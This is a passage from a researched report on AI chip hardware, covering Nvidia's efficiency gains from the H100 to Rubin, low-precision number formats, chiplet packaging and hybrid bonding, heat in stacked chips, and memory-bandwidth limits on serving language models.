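| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 16% |

In a May 2026 lecture in Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the overhead of current GPUs at about 11%. Removing all of it would make them only 1.12 times as efficient, so reducing overhead can provide little further gain.

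Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many weights, the numbers a neural network learns in training, are so close to zero that developers can set them to zero without much effect. Zeros in irregular positions would slow the hardware down, so Nvidia requires a fixed pattern with at most two non-zero weights in every group of four. The chip then stores and multiplies only those two, which doubles its peak speed.

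Hardly anyone has benefited from sparsity in practice. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) reports that nobody used the feature, because developers had to prune and retrain their models first. Without sparsity, Dally's thousandfold gain falls to 500-fold. Nvidia's newest generation, Rubin, can instead drop half of the intermediate results while a model runs, which requires no retraining. Sparsity could therefore still provide a real gain, but Rubin's official peak speed with sparsity is only 1.4 times its speed without it, and Nvidia has not published any data on how dropping these results affects accuracy.

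Much of the thousandfold gain came from turning a graphics processor into an AI chip. Nvidia designed the K20X for graphics and scientific computing, which need high-precision numbers and flexible instructions. AI needs less of both, so designers could improve performance by removing what it didn't need, but they can't repeat that gain.

Dally's figures are peak speeds, so they leave out improvements in software. He reported in the lecture that the H100 became 2.5 to 3 times as fast on standard AI tests through six months of software tuning alone.

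### From the H100 to Blackwell and Rubin

The specifications of Nvidia's last three generations show which of these sources still contribute. The figures for the H100, Blackwell and Rubin's speed come from Nvidia. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* describes Rubin as two chips of around 800 square millimetres each, made on a 3 nm process. The speeds below do not include sparsity, and one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second.

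| | H100 | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 4N (5 nm family) | 4NP (5 nm family) | 3 nm |
| Logic chips | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| 8-bit speed | 2 petaFLOP/s | 5 petaFLOP/s | 17.5 petaFLOP/s |
| 4-bit speed | not supported | 10 petaFLOP/s | 35 petaFLOP/s |
| Maximum power | 700 W | 1,200 W | 2,300 W |

Dividing each gain by the increase in transistors shows how much came from using them better:

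| Source of the gain | H100 to Blackwell | Blackwell to Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Second logic chip | × 2 | |
| Transistors per chip | × 1.3 | × 1.6 |
| 8-bit speed per transistor | × 0.96 | × 2.2 |
| Switch from 8 to 4 bits | × 2 | |
| Total | × 5 | × 3.5 |

Each Blackwell transistor did no more 8-bit arithmetic than an H100 transistor, and Nvidia used nearly the same manufacturing process for both chips. But the GB200 delivers 1.76 times as much 8-bit performance per dollar, because it is 2.5 times as fast and costs only about 1.4 times as much. At Epoch AI's prices, Nvidia charged 45% less per transistor. Memory capacity grew almost as much as the number of transistors, so a lower markup, rather than savings on memory, probably explains much of that drop. Buyers benefit from a lower markup just as they would from a technical advance, but Nvidia can't keep cutting its markup indefinitely.

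Rubin gained more from process technology. Its 1.6-fold increase in transistors per chip matches the gain in logic density that TSMC states for N3E over N5. The next gain will be much smaller, since N2 increases density by only 15 to 20%. Raising the total transistor count further would require more silicon in each package.

The rest of Rubin's gain came from its matrix units. According to Nvidia, each unit does twice as much work per clock cycle as one in Blackwell, because it multiplies longer rows of numbers at once. Rubin also has 224 of the processor blocks that contain these units, 1.4 times as many as a full Blackwell Ultra, the version of Blackwell in the GB300. Together these changes account for a factor of 2.8. The remaining factor of 1.25 probably comes mostly from a higher clock frequency, which uses more power. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance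 to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reports that Nvidia raised the power rating from 1,800 to 2,300 watts to allow higher clock frequencies and faster memory.

Nvidia concentrated these improvements on short number formats. Rubin performs 4 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, four times as many as the H100, with 4.2 times as many transistors. 16-bit operations per transistor have therefore not increased in four years, while 8-bit operations per transistor have doubled. Designers can devote more of the chip to short formats, but other steps then limit its speed. For example, language models also require calculating exponentials, and Nvidia made Rubin's processor blocks up to four times as fast at this as Blackwell's to keep pace with the matrix units.

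Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own, including electricity and the data centre, compared with $1.84 for a GB200. On those estimates, Rubin's peak speed per dollar is 1.8 times the GB200's. Nvidia began selling the two chips in volume about two years apart, which implies that price-performance doubles in a little under two and a half years. That is close to the long-term trend but slower than Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025.

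Results vary more widely on actual work. The cloud company CoreWeave ran the language model DeepSeek R1 on an early Rubin system. Ibarra and colleagues calculated that generating text on Rubin cost about two-thirds as much as on a GB200 with current software when each user received up to 100 tokens (word fragments) per second. At 200 tokens per second, where memory speed matters more, it cost one-third as much. Nvidia advertises a tenfold cost reduction, but for highly interactive use.

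### Why the move from 32 bits to 4 cannot be repeated

Shorter numbers take less energy to move and to compute with. The energy needed to move a number is proportional to its length, and the energy needed for addition is roughly proportional to length too. Multiplication saves more, because every bit of one number is multiplied by every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Dally's 2023 figures for a 45-nanometre process are 3.7 picojoules for a 32-bit floating-point multiplication and 1.1 for a 16-bit one.

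AI can use short numbers because a neural network adds up thousands of products, and small errors in them largely cancel out. But four bits can represent only 16 values. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, compensates by giving every block of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, which stretches or compresses the range of representable values to fit that block. The scale factor adds half a bit per number, so the format uses 4.5 bits per number.

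Choosing the range well also improves accuracy. If the largest number in a block is far from the others, a range that includes it leaves wide gaps between the values available for the rest. Cutting off such outliers creates a large error in a few numbers but reduces the error in most. Dally says in the lecture that with the best cut-off, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6.

These methods work well enough for training, which is more sensitive to errors than running a finished model. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that Nvidia trained on 10 trillion tokens. It was about as accurate as the same model trained with 8-bit numbers, although a small gap in training error appeared late in the run. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (2026) compares several methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters and finds that some layers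 must stay at higher precision.

Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halved their length three times. Only two more halvings are possible, since the second would leave a single bit. If speed is inversely proportional to length, the first three halvings increased it eightfold, and the remaining two could increase it at most fourfold.

Those last halvings would also reduce accuracy more than the earlier ones. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) models the capacity of a neural network as a function of the bits per weight and finds that each additional bit adds less than the one before. Removing bits from a long number therefore loses almost no capacity, but removing them from a very short one loses a lot. Developers can make up for the loss with more weights. The study compares models that need similar amounts of memory, including one with 12 billion 4-bit weights and one with 31 billion 1-bit weights. The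 larger model needs about 2.6 times as many multiplications per token, so even if 1-bit arithmetic were four times as fast as 4-bit arithmetic, the larger model would run only about 1.5 times as fast as the smaller one.

Rubin can already store weights in fewer than 4 bits. Each weight is stored as a 3-bit number that points to one of eight values in a table shared by 512 weights. Including its share of the table, a weight takes up 3.125 bits. The chip looks up the value and then multiplies it as an 8-bit number, so the method reduces memory use and data transfer but not computation.

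Dally is more optimistic than Epoch AI, which sees little or no room below 4 bits. He expects formats with "quite a bit less than four bits" and notes that compression can store some data in less than one bit per symbol on average. He also promotes logarithmic numbers, which store only an exponent and can be multiplied by addition. In a 4-bit example, their largest relative error is 9%, versus 13% for floating-point numbers. But he concedes that going below 4 bits will be harder than the earlier steps. His examples mostly concern storage or modest gains in accuracy, and none would provide another factor of 32.

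### Specialised chips on older processes

If a chip's design matters more than its manufacturing process, a specialised chip made with an old process might match a GPU made with a new one. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, tests this for a 12 nm process, which it describes as the most advanced that US export rules left open to China when they took effect.

The study first asks how much a better process would help if the design stayed the same. It divides a program's running time into parts limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays, and calculates

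speed-up = 1 / (memory share / memory speed-up + arithmetic share / arithmetic speed-up + delay share / delay speed-up)

Between 12 nm and 3 nm, 6.7 times as many arithmetic units fit into the same area and each runs 2.165 times as fast, so arithmetic speeds up 14.5-fold. Memory bandwidth does not improve, because it depends on separate memory chips. With the shares that the study uses for language models, and delays that shrink with the square root of the additional area, this gives

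1 / (0.26 / 1 + 0.64 / 14.5 + 0.10 / 2.6) ≈ 2.9

Going from 7 nm to 3 nm improves performance by a factor of only 1.45. This result depends heavily on the assumption about memory. Real chips get faster memory along with more transistors (Blackwell has 2.4 times the H100's bandwidth), so the additional arithmetic units are more useful than the formula suggests.

The second part of the study compares Nvidia's GPUs with Galileo, a design that exists only as a computer model. Galileo consists of many small identical processors, each with its own arithmetic unit and a share of the chip's memory. It leaves out hardware that AI does not need, such as 64-bit arithmetic and the GPU's large temporary storage. Each processor sends data directly to the processors that will need it, which reduces traffic to the main memory.

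| | Galileo G7 | A100 | Galileo G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12 nm | 7 nm | 12 nm | 5 nm |
| Chip area | 498 mm² | 840 mm² | 830 mm² | 840 mm² |
| 16-bit speed (trillions per second) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Memory | 16 GB | 40 GB | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Galileo's speed-up, running models | 2.5× | | 1.4× | |
| Galileo's speed-up, training | 2.2× | | 1.1× | |

The speed-ups are averages over six models from MLPerf, a standard set of AI tests. Five of the models handle image classification, object detection, medical imaging, speech recognition and product recommendation, and the sixth is the language model BERT. Galileo trained BERT more slowly than the H100, which can switch to 8-bit numbers. According to the study, a 12 nm chip could use 8-bit numbers too.

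BERT is tiny compared with current language models. The study argues that large language models have a similar structure, but it did not simulate one, and a G5's 32 gigabytes of memory could not hold a large one. The results make it plausible that specialisation can compensate for being one or two process generations behind on the tested workloads, but they are weak evidence that 12 nm chips could compete with the H100 on today's largest models. Nvidia has since introduced two faster generations.

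Specialisation also carries a risk, because AI models change while a chip is in development. A chip takes about 18 months to go from detailed design to working hardware, according to the study's estimate. Dally gives the example of DeepSeek V3, which used an unusual form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. A chip with the older form of attention built into its circuits would have run the model badly. Nvidia therefore builds only matrix multiplication and other widely useful operations into its hardware and leaves the rest programmable.

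Designers can combine specialisation with a new process, so Galileo's roughly twofold advantage over the A100 is also an estimate of the gain GPUs could get from better design. Nvidia has already achieved part of that gain. Blackwell, for example, has extra memory beside its matrix units to reduce data traffic.

### Energy efficiency

Epoch AI's November 2026 overview gives two inconsistent rates for the growth in energy efficiency of leading AI chips, about 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years. Doubling every 2.7 years is only 29% a year, while growth of 40% a year would double efficiency in just over two years. The overview's own example is closer to the lower rate. The B200 of 2024, a Blackwell chip, performs about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, which is growth of 32% a year.

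For the four years from the H100 to Rubin, the rate depends on the number format:

| Comparison | Gain in operations per joule | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits on both chips | 1.2× | 5% |
| 8 bits on both chips | 2.7× | 28% |
| 8 bits on the H100, 4 bits on Rubin | 5.3× | 52% |

At 16 bits, Rubin performs 1.7 × 10¹² operations per joule, fewer than Meta's MTIA accelerator did in 2024. A forecast that extends the 40% trend should therefore specify the number format. Once formats stop getting shorter, the 8-bit trend of 28% a year is a better guide, though even that rate was partly due to Nvidia shifting transistors towards short formats.

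Nvidia's research group has built a small 5 nm test chip that performs 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule when half of its input values are zero. Rubin performs about 15 trillion without sparsity. The comparison favors the test chip, which has no high-bandwidth memory and reaches this efficiency at only 0.46 volts. Its clock frequency ranges from 152 megahertz at low voltage to 1,760 megahertz at high voltage, so matching the speed of a chip at full voltage could take more than ten times as much silicon. Using more silicon to save energy becomes more attractive if electricity is scarcer than chips.

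Further gains from lower-energy arithmetic alone would be limited. In an experimental accelerator that Dally analysed, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, and storing and moving data used the rest. Even if arithmetic used no energy, the accelerator's efficiency would not quite double.

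## Stacking chips and building larger packages

Manufacturers can also put more transistors in a package by adding silicon, as Nvidia did with the second logic chip in Blackwell. Because one lithographic exposure covers at most 26 × 33 millimetres, a larger processor usually consists of several chips, known as chiplets. Designers can place chiplets side by side, stack them, or spread them over an area nearly as large as a wafer. The number of transistors per package can grow faster than Moore's law predicts, but customers pay for every additional piece of silicon, and stacked chips are hard to cool.

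### How small chips save silicon

Small chips waste less of a wafer than large ones, because yield falls exponentially with area: Y = exp(−A × D), where A is the area and D is the defect density. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 45% of 8 cm² chips work, compared with 82% of 2 cm² chips. To obtain 8 cm² of working silicon, a manufacturer has to process 17.8 cm² of wafer if it makes one large chip, but 9.8 cm² if it makes four small ones.

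The 45% saving depends entirely on testing the chips before assembly. Without testing, the package would work only if all four chips did, and the chance of that is 0.82⁴, or again 45%.

In practice, the saving is smaller. Chiplets need extra area for the links between them. If this adds 10%, the silicon required rises from 9.8 to 11 cm². If switching off faulty parts also raises the share of usable large chips to 60%, chiplets save only 18 to 27%.

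### Side by side

The cheapest way to connect chiplets is to solder them to an organic substrate, a layered plastic board with copper wires. According to *PlaceIT* (2025), the solder bumps are 150 to 200 micrometres apart, which severely limits the number of wires. A silicon bridge, a small piece of silicon under the edges of two neighbouring chips, allows bumps 30 to 60 micrometres apart and about ten times as many wires. An interposer extends this fine wiring under all the chips. TSMC's version is called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".

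The UCIe consortium, which publishes a common standard for links between chiplets, has set targets for each type of connection. Das Sharma (2025), in *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification*, lists them:

| | Organic substrate | Bridge or interposer | Stacked chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between connections | 100–130 µm | 25–55 µm | 1–9 µm |
| Maximum length of a link | 25 mm | 2 mm | almost zero |
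| Bandwidth per mm of chip edge | 28–370 GB/s | 165–2,634 GB/s | not applicable |
| Bandwidth per mm² | 22–192 GB/s | 188–1,646 GB/s | 4,000–300,000 GB/s |
| Energy per bit | 0.5–0.75 pJ | 0.25–0.5 pJ | 0.01–0.05 pJ |

Existing links can use more energy than these targets. *On-Package Memory with Universal Chiplet Interconnect Express (UCIe)* (Das Sharma, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured 0.9 picojoules per bit for HBM3, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory.

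Chips that lie side by side can exchange data only across their edges. Doubling a square chip's width quadruples the area available for arithmetic but only doubles its edge length. At the highest speed in the table, a 26-millimetre edge could carry 68 terabytes per second. The link would then use about 270 watts, over a tenth of the Nvidia Rubin's maximum power, and leave no room on that edge for connections to memory.

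More closely spaced bumps provide more connections without faster signals. Intel has reduced the bump spacing on its newest bridges from 45 to about 35 micrometres, which increases bumps per area by 65%, according to Ahmad, DC and colleagues (2026) in *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*. At spacings below 25 micrometres, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and missing connections become much more likely.

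### One chip on top of another

Hybrid bonding avoids this problem because it uses no solder. The factory covers both surfaces with an insulator that contains copper pads, then polishes them until the insulator is extremely flat and the copper is a few nanometres below it. It presses the surfaces together so that the insulators stick, then heats them so that the copper expands and the pads join.

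TSMC calls its version SoIC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today* puts the distance between connections at 9 micrometres in 2023 and 6 in 2025, with 4.5 planned for 2029. The number of connections per area grows with the inverse square of this distance, so going from 6 to 4.5 micrometres allows 1.8 times as many.

The orientation of the chips matters as much as the spacing. If the wiring of one chip faces the back of the other, signals have to pass through vertical holes in the silicon, which are relatively large and take space away from transistors. The chip designer Broadcom says a real design of this kind has about 1,500 signals per square millimetre. A design in which the wiring of both chips is face to face can have 14,000.

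If a stacked link met UCIe's target for connections 9 micrometres apart, it could carry the same 68 terabytes per second through 17 square millimetres, using about 27 watts instead of 270. Das Sharma, who chairs the UCIe consortium, told The Next Platform that stacking provides "more bandwidth than we know what to do with" (*UCI-Express Cranks Up Chiplet Interconnect Speeds*, 2025).

Researchers have placed connections much closer together by bonding whole wafers before cutting them. In May 2026 Imec and the bonding-machine maker EV Group (2026) presented connections only 200 nanometres apart, or about 25 million per square millimetre. The pads on the two wafers were misaligned by less than 40 nanometres everywhere. But manufacturers who bond whole wafers cannot discard faulty chips first. If 82% of the 2 cm² chips on each wafer worked, only 67% of the stacked pairs would work, even if every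 bond did. Bonding individual tested chips avoids this loss, but is harder to do as precisely.

Hybrid bonding joins finished chips, whereas CFETs stack transistors within a single chip. It is already in commercial use, including in AMD's MI300 accelerators. Fujitsu's Monaka, a server processor due for volume production in 2027, stacks four N2 chips containing processor cores on N5 chips that contain only SRAM. Its designers chose the older spacing of 9 micrometres and avoided stacking logic on logic because of heat. Nvidia plans to stack logic on logic in 2028 with Feynman, the generation after Rubin, according to heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM*.

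### Packages as large as a wafer

TSMC measures interposer size in reticles, where one reticle is the area of one full exposure. According to TSMC, its silicon interposers grew from 1 to 3.3 reticles in about a decade. It has since shifted development to interposers that use small silicon bridges, and it plans to make them much larger. The table combines dates from TSMC with details from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* and Nenni's (2026) *TSMC Technology Symposium 2026 Overview*.

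| Year | Size in reticles | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.3 | 8 memory stacks |
| 2026 | 5.5 | up to 12 memory stacks |
| 2027 | 9.5 | 12 memory stacks of a newer type |
| 2028 | 14 | about 10 large logic chips, 20 memory stacks |
| 2029 | more than 14 | up to 24 memory stacks |
| 2029 | 40 (wafer-sized system) | up to 64 memory stacks |

A 14-reticle interposer has an area of about 12,000 square millimetres, slightly more than a CD. The many parts on it must be attached very reliably, because one bad joint can ruin a package full of expensive chips. TrendForce (2026) reports that 98 to 99% of TSMC's 5.5-reticle packages work. A package with 30 chips and memory stacks can reach 98% only if no more than about one attachment in 1,500 fails.

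Large rectangles also fit badly on round wafers. A wafer has room for only three interposers of 100 × 120 millimetres, which cover half of its area. A square panel 310 millimetres wide would fit six, covering three quarters of its area. *台積電（TSMC）的護城河從製程精度轉為封裝面積* (黃, 2026), a commentary on TSMC's plans, estimates that panels would cut packaging costs by 10%. TSMC does not expect panels to replace wafers soon for the largest processors, and says wafers can support packages with up to 58 large chips (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon*).

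Packages also bend, because silicon and plastic expand by different amounts when they warm up. Intel has shown a test package 240 millimetres wide, with an area of 67 reticles, but Ahmad and colleagues saw that it was severely warped.

TSMC's wafer-sized system will connect many separate chips. The American company Cerebras instead makes a single processor from nearly a whole wafer, by adding wiring between the areas that the lithography machine exposes separately. The largest square that fits on a wafer is 212 millimetres wide and has an area of 450 square centimetres. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a chip of that size would have 45 defects on average, so it needs spare processor cores and wiring that can bypass the broken ones.

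### More transistors, but hardly cheaper ones

TSMC expects the number of logic transistors per package to grow 48-fold between 2024 and 2029. Density would increase 4-fold, and the number of logic chips would increase 12-fold, from two to 24, stacked in pairs. At the pace of Moore's law, the number of transistors would grow only 5.7-fold in five years.

The comparison favors TSMC because it starts from a package with 7 nm chips, while Nvidia's best accelerators of 2024 already used a process from the 5 nm family. Logic density increases only 2.4-fold from that family to A14. Designers may also use the lower chip in each pair for memory to limit heat, as Fujitsu does. That would leave 12 chips for logic. The number of logic transistors would then grow 14-fold, still doubling every 16 months.

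This pace cannot last until 2040. The largest square that fits on a wafer has an area of about 52 reticles, so interposers made on wafers can grow less than fourfold after 2028. Panels could be larger, but manufacturers would first have to solve warping and cooling problems.

A larger package doesn't make transistors cheaper either, because ten chips need the same amount of silicon whether they are packaged together or separately. Tom's Hardware expects the largest packages of the 2030s to cost about ten times as much as those of the mid-2020s. Wafers reportedly cost $16,000 for N5 and $30,000 for N2. Even if an A14 wafer costs no more than an N2 wafer, its 2.4-fold gain in density over N5 provides only 1.3 times as many transistors per dollar.

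Some savings remain, but each is available only once. SRAM hardly shrinks any more, so making it on a separate N5 chip costs little more than half as much as making it in N2. Companies can also reuse a chiplet in several products and spread its design cost over more sales. Smaller chips could reduce waste further, but in the example above even a perfect yield would cut the silicon required by only 18%, from 9.8 to 8 cm².

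### Why stacked chips overheat

Every layer of a stack produces heat, but the surface that touches the cooler stays the same size. Suppose that each of N layers gives off q watts per square millimetre and that all the heat leaves through the top. If R is the thermal resistance between the top layer and the coolant, and r the resistance between neighbouring layers, the bottom layer is hotter than the coolant by

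q × (N × R + N(N − 1)/2 × r)

The first part grows in proportion to the number of layers, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number, so adding a second identical layer more than doubles the temperature rise. Higher temperatures also increase leakage, which produces more heat.

The cooling problem depends on how the chips are arranged. Barua, Udoy and Aziz (2026) explain in *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* that chips placed side by side mainly warm each other through the interposer and the shared lid. Memory stacked on logic produces less heat than the logic, but it also tolerates less heat and blocks the logic's path to the cooler. When logic is stacked on logic, the heat is worst where the busiest parts of the two chips overlap, so designers can lower the peak temperature by moving those parts apart.

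Imec simulated a GPU with four memory stacks on top, each made of 12 memory chips, and a cooler above them. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) reports that the GPU peaked at 141.7 °C during AI training, compared with 69.1 °C when the memory was beside it. Imec then removed the logic chip at the base of each memory stack, merged memory stacks, improved the heat-conducting silicon, cooled the package from both sides and halved the GPU's clock frequency. Together these changes lowered the peak to 70.8 °C.

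Halving the GPU frequency alone lowered the temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C and slowed training steps by 28%. Imec still calculates that this arrangement gives more performance per area than placing memory beside the GPU, because four GPUs fit into one package. Each GPU does less work, though, and the buyer still pays for all four, so the arrangement saves space but may not save money.

Two other studies show how much the result depends on power. In simulations for *A3D-MoE* (2025), 12 layers of memory trapped so much heat that the researchers had to cap the system's power to keep the memory below 95 °C. *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026) describes a design with only four memory layers that stays below 75 °C. Its logic chip uses a 12 nm process and runs at 1 gigahertz. The published specifications imply that the chip's arithmetic units use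 about 0.15 watts per square millimetre at full speed. Rubin uses up to 2,300 watts, including the power for its memory, and has 1,600 square millimetres of logic. That is nearly ten times as much power per square millimetre.

The limit is even stricter for logic stacked on logic. If the cooler can remove only as much heat as one layer produces at full speed, two layers have to run at half power each. If the voltage can fall in proportion to the frequency, power falls with the cube of the frequency, so each layer runs at 79% of full speed and the pair is 1.6 times as fast as one layer. If the voltage is already at its practical minimum, each layer runs at half speed and the pair is no faster than one layer. Either way, the buyer pays for twice as much silicon. Stacked logic therefore needs better cooling or less energy per operation.

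Stacking also makes power delivery harder. At 0.7 volts, logic that uses 2,000 watts draws nearly 2,900 amperes, and in a stack some of that current has to pass through one chip to reach the other.

### Thinner joints and liquid in the silicon

Replacing solder with hybrid bonding removes a thick layer that conducts heat badly. However, *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (2026) notes that heat crosses the boundaries between materials less easily as the copper pads shrink. Samsung compared the two methods for memory stacks beside a GPU. Ahmad and colleagues report that hybrid bonding reduced the stack's thermal resistance by about 19%, but reduced the total thermal resistance between the memory and a liquid coolant by only 7.7%. That would allow about 4% more power at the same temperature.

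*Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) proposes an interposer made of boron nitride instead of silicon to carry heat away from stacked GPUs and memory.

Bringing the coolant closer to the chips has a much larger effect. A conventional cold plate sits on the chips or on a metal lid above them, with a soft material in between that fills the gaps and slows the heat. TSMC instead etched tiny pillars into the backs of the chips and let water flow between them. Its test package had heaters covering about half of a 3.3-reticle interposer, or roughly 1,400 square millimetres. With water at 40 °C, Ahmad and colleagues give these results:

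| Cooling method | Heat removed | Per mm² of heated silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Cold plate on a lid, 1–2 litres per minute | 1.9–2.3 kW | 1.4–1.7 W |
| Cold plate on the chips, 1–2 litres per minute | 2.5–3.0 kW | 1.8–2.2 W |
| Pillars, 4 litres per minute | 4.0 kW | 2.9 W |
| Pillars, 8 litres per minute | 5.3 kW | 3.9 W |

Two layers that each drew as much power as Rubin would give off up to 2.9 watts of heat per square millimetre, which is too much for either type of cold plate but which the pillars could handle. Three layers would exceed the best result. A real stack would also be harder to cool than the test setup, where the heaters were spread evenly and no heat had to cross another logic chip.

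Microsoft has tried a similar method on a working Nvidia GH200, cutting straight channels into the GPU's silicon. This reduced the thermal resistance between the GPU and the coolant by 51 to 60%. In six months of tests, Microsoft recorded nine possible blockages in about 4,370 observations and no measurable erosion of the silicon. The results make liquid cooling inside the package plausible, but Microsoft is still testing how reliably whole clusters would run.

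Large packages may need such cooling even without many layers. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects its packaging methods to raise system performance to 50 times the 2024 level by 2029. If that applies to one package, and energy efficiency keeps improving by 28% a year, power would have to rise about 15-fold, from Blackwell's 1,200 watts to roughly 17 kilowatts. That is more heat per unit of interposer area than TSMC's cold plates removed, but less than its pillars did.

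### Optical links inside the package

Even a large package has to exchange data with others. Electrical signals weaken quickly over longer wires, especially at high speeds, and the circuits that restore them use energy. Data centres therefore use light for longer distances. Conventional systems convert between electrical and optical signals in pluggable modules on the circuit board, some distance from the processor. Co-packaged optics moves the conversion into the processor's package, so the electrical signals travel a much shorter distance.

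TSMC's version, COUPE, places an electronic chip on top of a photonic chip, which guides light through tiny channels. Ring-shaped modulators on the photonic chip switch the light on and off to encode 200 gigabits per second. Production of the first version, which sits on the package substrate, was due to begin in 2026. TSMC says this version is twice as energy-efficient as a pluggable module and has a tenth of the delay. Nenni reports efficiency up to 10 times higher and delay up to 20 times lower, probably for a later version mounted on the interposer.

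The short connections between chiplets remain electrical. *Link Quality Aware Pathfinding for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026) finds that, at those distances, long-range optical links use more energy than short electrical ones. Nvidia likewise plans to offer both copper and co-packaged optics for connecting its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs*.

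The processor's heat also interferes with optical parts. A ring modulator works at a precise wavelength, which shifts when the ring warms up, so the ring needs a small heater and a control circuit to keep its temperature steady. The chip company Marvell compared several positions for an optical chip beside a processor at full power. Ahmad and colleagues report that the optical chip warmed by less than 5 °C on the substrate but by about 25 °C on a silicon interposer, where its temperature could rise by 120 °C per second. Marvell therefore prefers the substrate, even though connections there are about 130 micrometres apart, compared with 40 to 45 on the interposer.

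## Memory and the movement of data

Adding logic to a package makes it faster only if its memory can supply data fast enough. When a language model generates text, the accelerator does little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so memory often keeps its speed far below its peak FLOP/s. Memory has also improved more slowly than logic for most of the past decade, and its price rose steeply in 2025 and 2026.

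### The roofline rule

Engineers use a simple rule to find out which part of a chip limits a program. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends it for matching chips to workloads:

achieved speed = the lower of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. The program's speed rises with this number until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat.

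Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) lists a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips at 1,080 petaFLOP/s for 4-bit numbers, with a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. Each chip therefore has a peak of 15 petaFLOP/s and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second. To reach that peak, it must perform 1,875 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory.

Suppose the chip runs a model with 100 billion 4-bit weights, which take up 50 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, it has to read every weight and use it for one multiplication and one addition. That is 200 billion operations, or 4 per byte, so the achieved speed is

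8 × 10¹² bytes/s × 4 operations/byte = 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

or 0.2% of the peak. Reading the weights takes 6.25 milliseconds, which limits the user to 160 tokens per second. A chip with twice the FLOP/s and the same memory would still generate 160.

Most of the energy also goes into moving data. Ho and colleagues estimate that fetching numbers from separate memory chips takes 5 picojoules per bit. At that rate, reading the weights takes 2 joules per token, while the arithmetic takes about 0.02 joules at Blackwell's peak efficiency.

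Serving many users at once makes much better use of the chip, because the chip can apply each weight to all their requests before fetching the next. With 500 users it does 2,000 operations per byte, enough to reach its peak. It then generates 75,000 tokens per second in total, or 150 for each user.

The same calculation gives the number of users that other chips need. The H100 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* and the B200 figures from its *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Nvidia announced Rubin's bandwidth in January 2026.

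| Chip | Peak speed | Bandwidth | Operations per byte needed | Users needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (8 bits) | 1.98 petaFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 590 | 295 |
| B200 (4 bits) | 9 petaFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 1,125 | 280 |
| GB300 (4 bits) | 15 petaFLOP/s | 8 TB/s | 1,875 | 470 |
| Rubin (4 bits) | 35 petaFLOP/s | 22 TB/s | 1,590 | 400 |

Switching from 8 to 4 bits did not change the balance between arithmetic and memory much, because it halves the data and doubles the arithmetic speed. The GB300 needs more users than the B200 because Nvidia raised its 4-bit speed without making the memory faster.

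### Long conversations

The users share the weights, but each has a separate conversation. For every earlier token in that conversation, the model stores numbers called keys and values so that it does not have to recalculate them. It reads this cache each time it generates a token.

Epoch AI calculates that the cache for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens takes up 0.28 gigabytes in Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights and an unusually compact cache. If the 500 users in the example each had a cache of that size, the GB300 would have to read 189 gigabytes per step instead of 50. Each user would get 42 tokens per second, and the chip would run at 28% of its peak. Adding users could not raise that figure above about 40%, because each new user adds another cache to read. If the conversations were three times as long, the chip's 288 gigabytes of memory would hold only about 285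 of them.

Reading a prompt is different. The model can process all its tokens in parallel, so this step needs much more arithmetic per byte. Operators combine the two kinds of work, and process new prompts with the arithmetic units that would otherwise wait for memory. For a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, Epoch AI estimates the time to serve B users as

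the higher of 1.5 × B and (869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The first expression is the time for arithmetic, and the second is the time for reading memory. Memory limits the speed up to about 870 users, and arithmetic limits it beyond that. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the crossover falls to 130 users, because the arithmetic for relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length.

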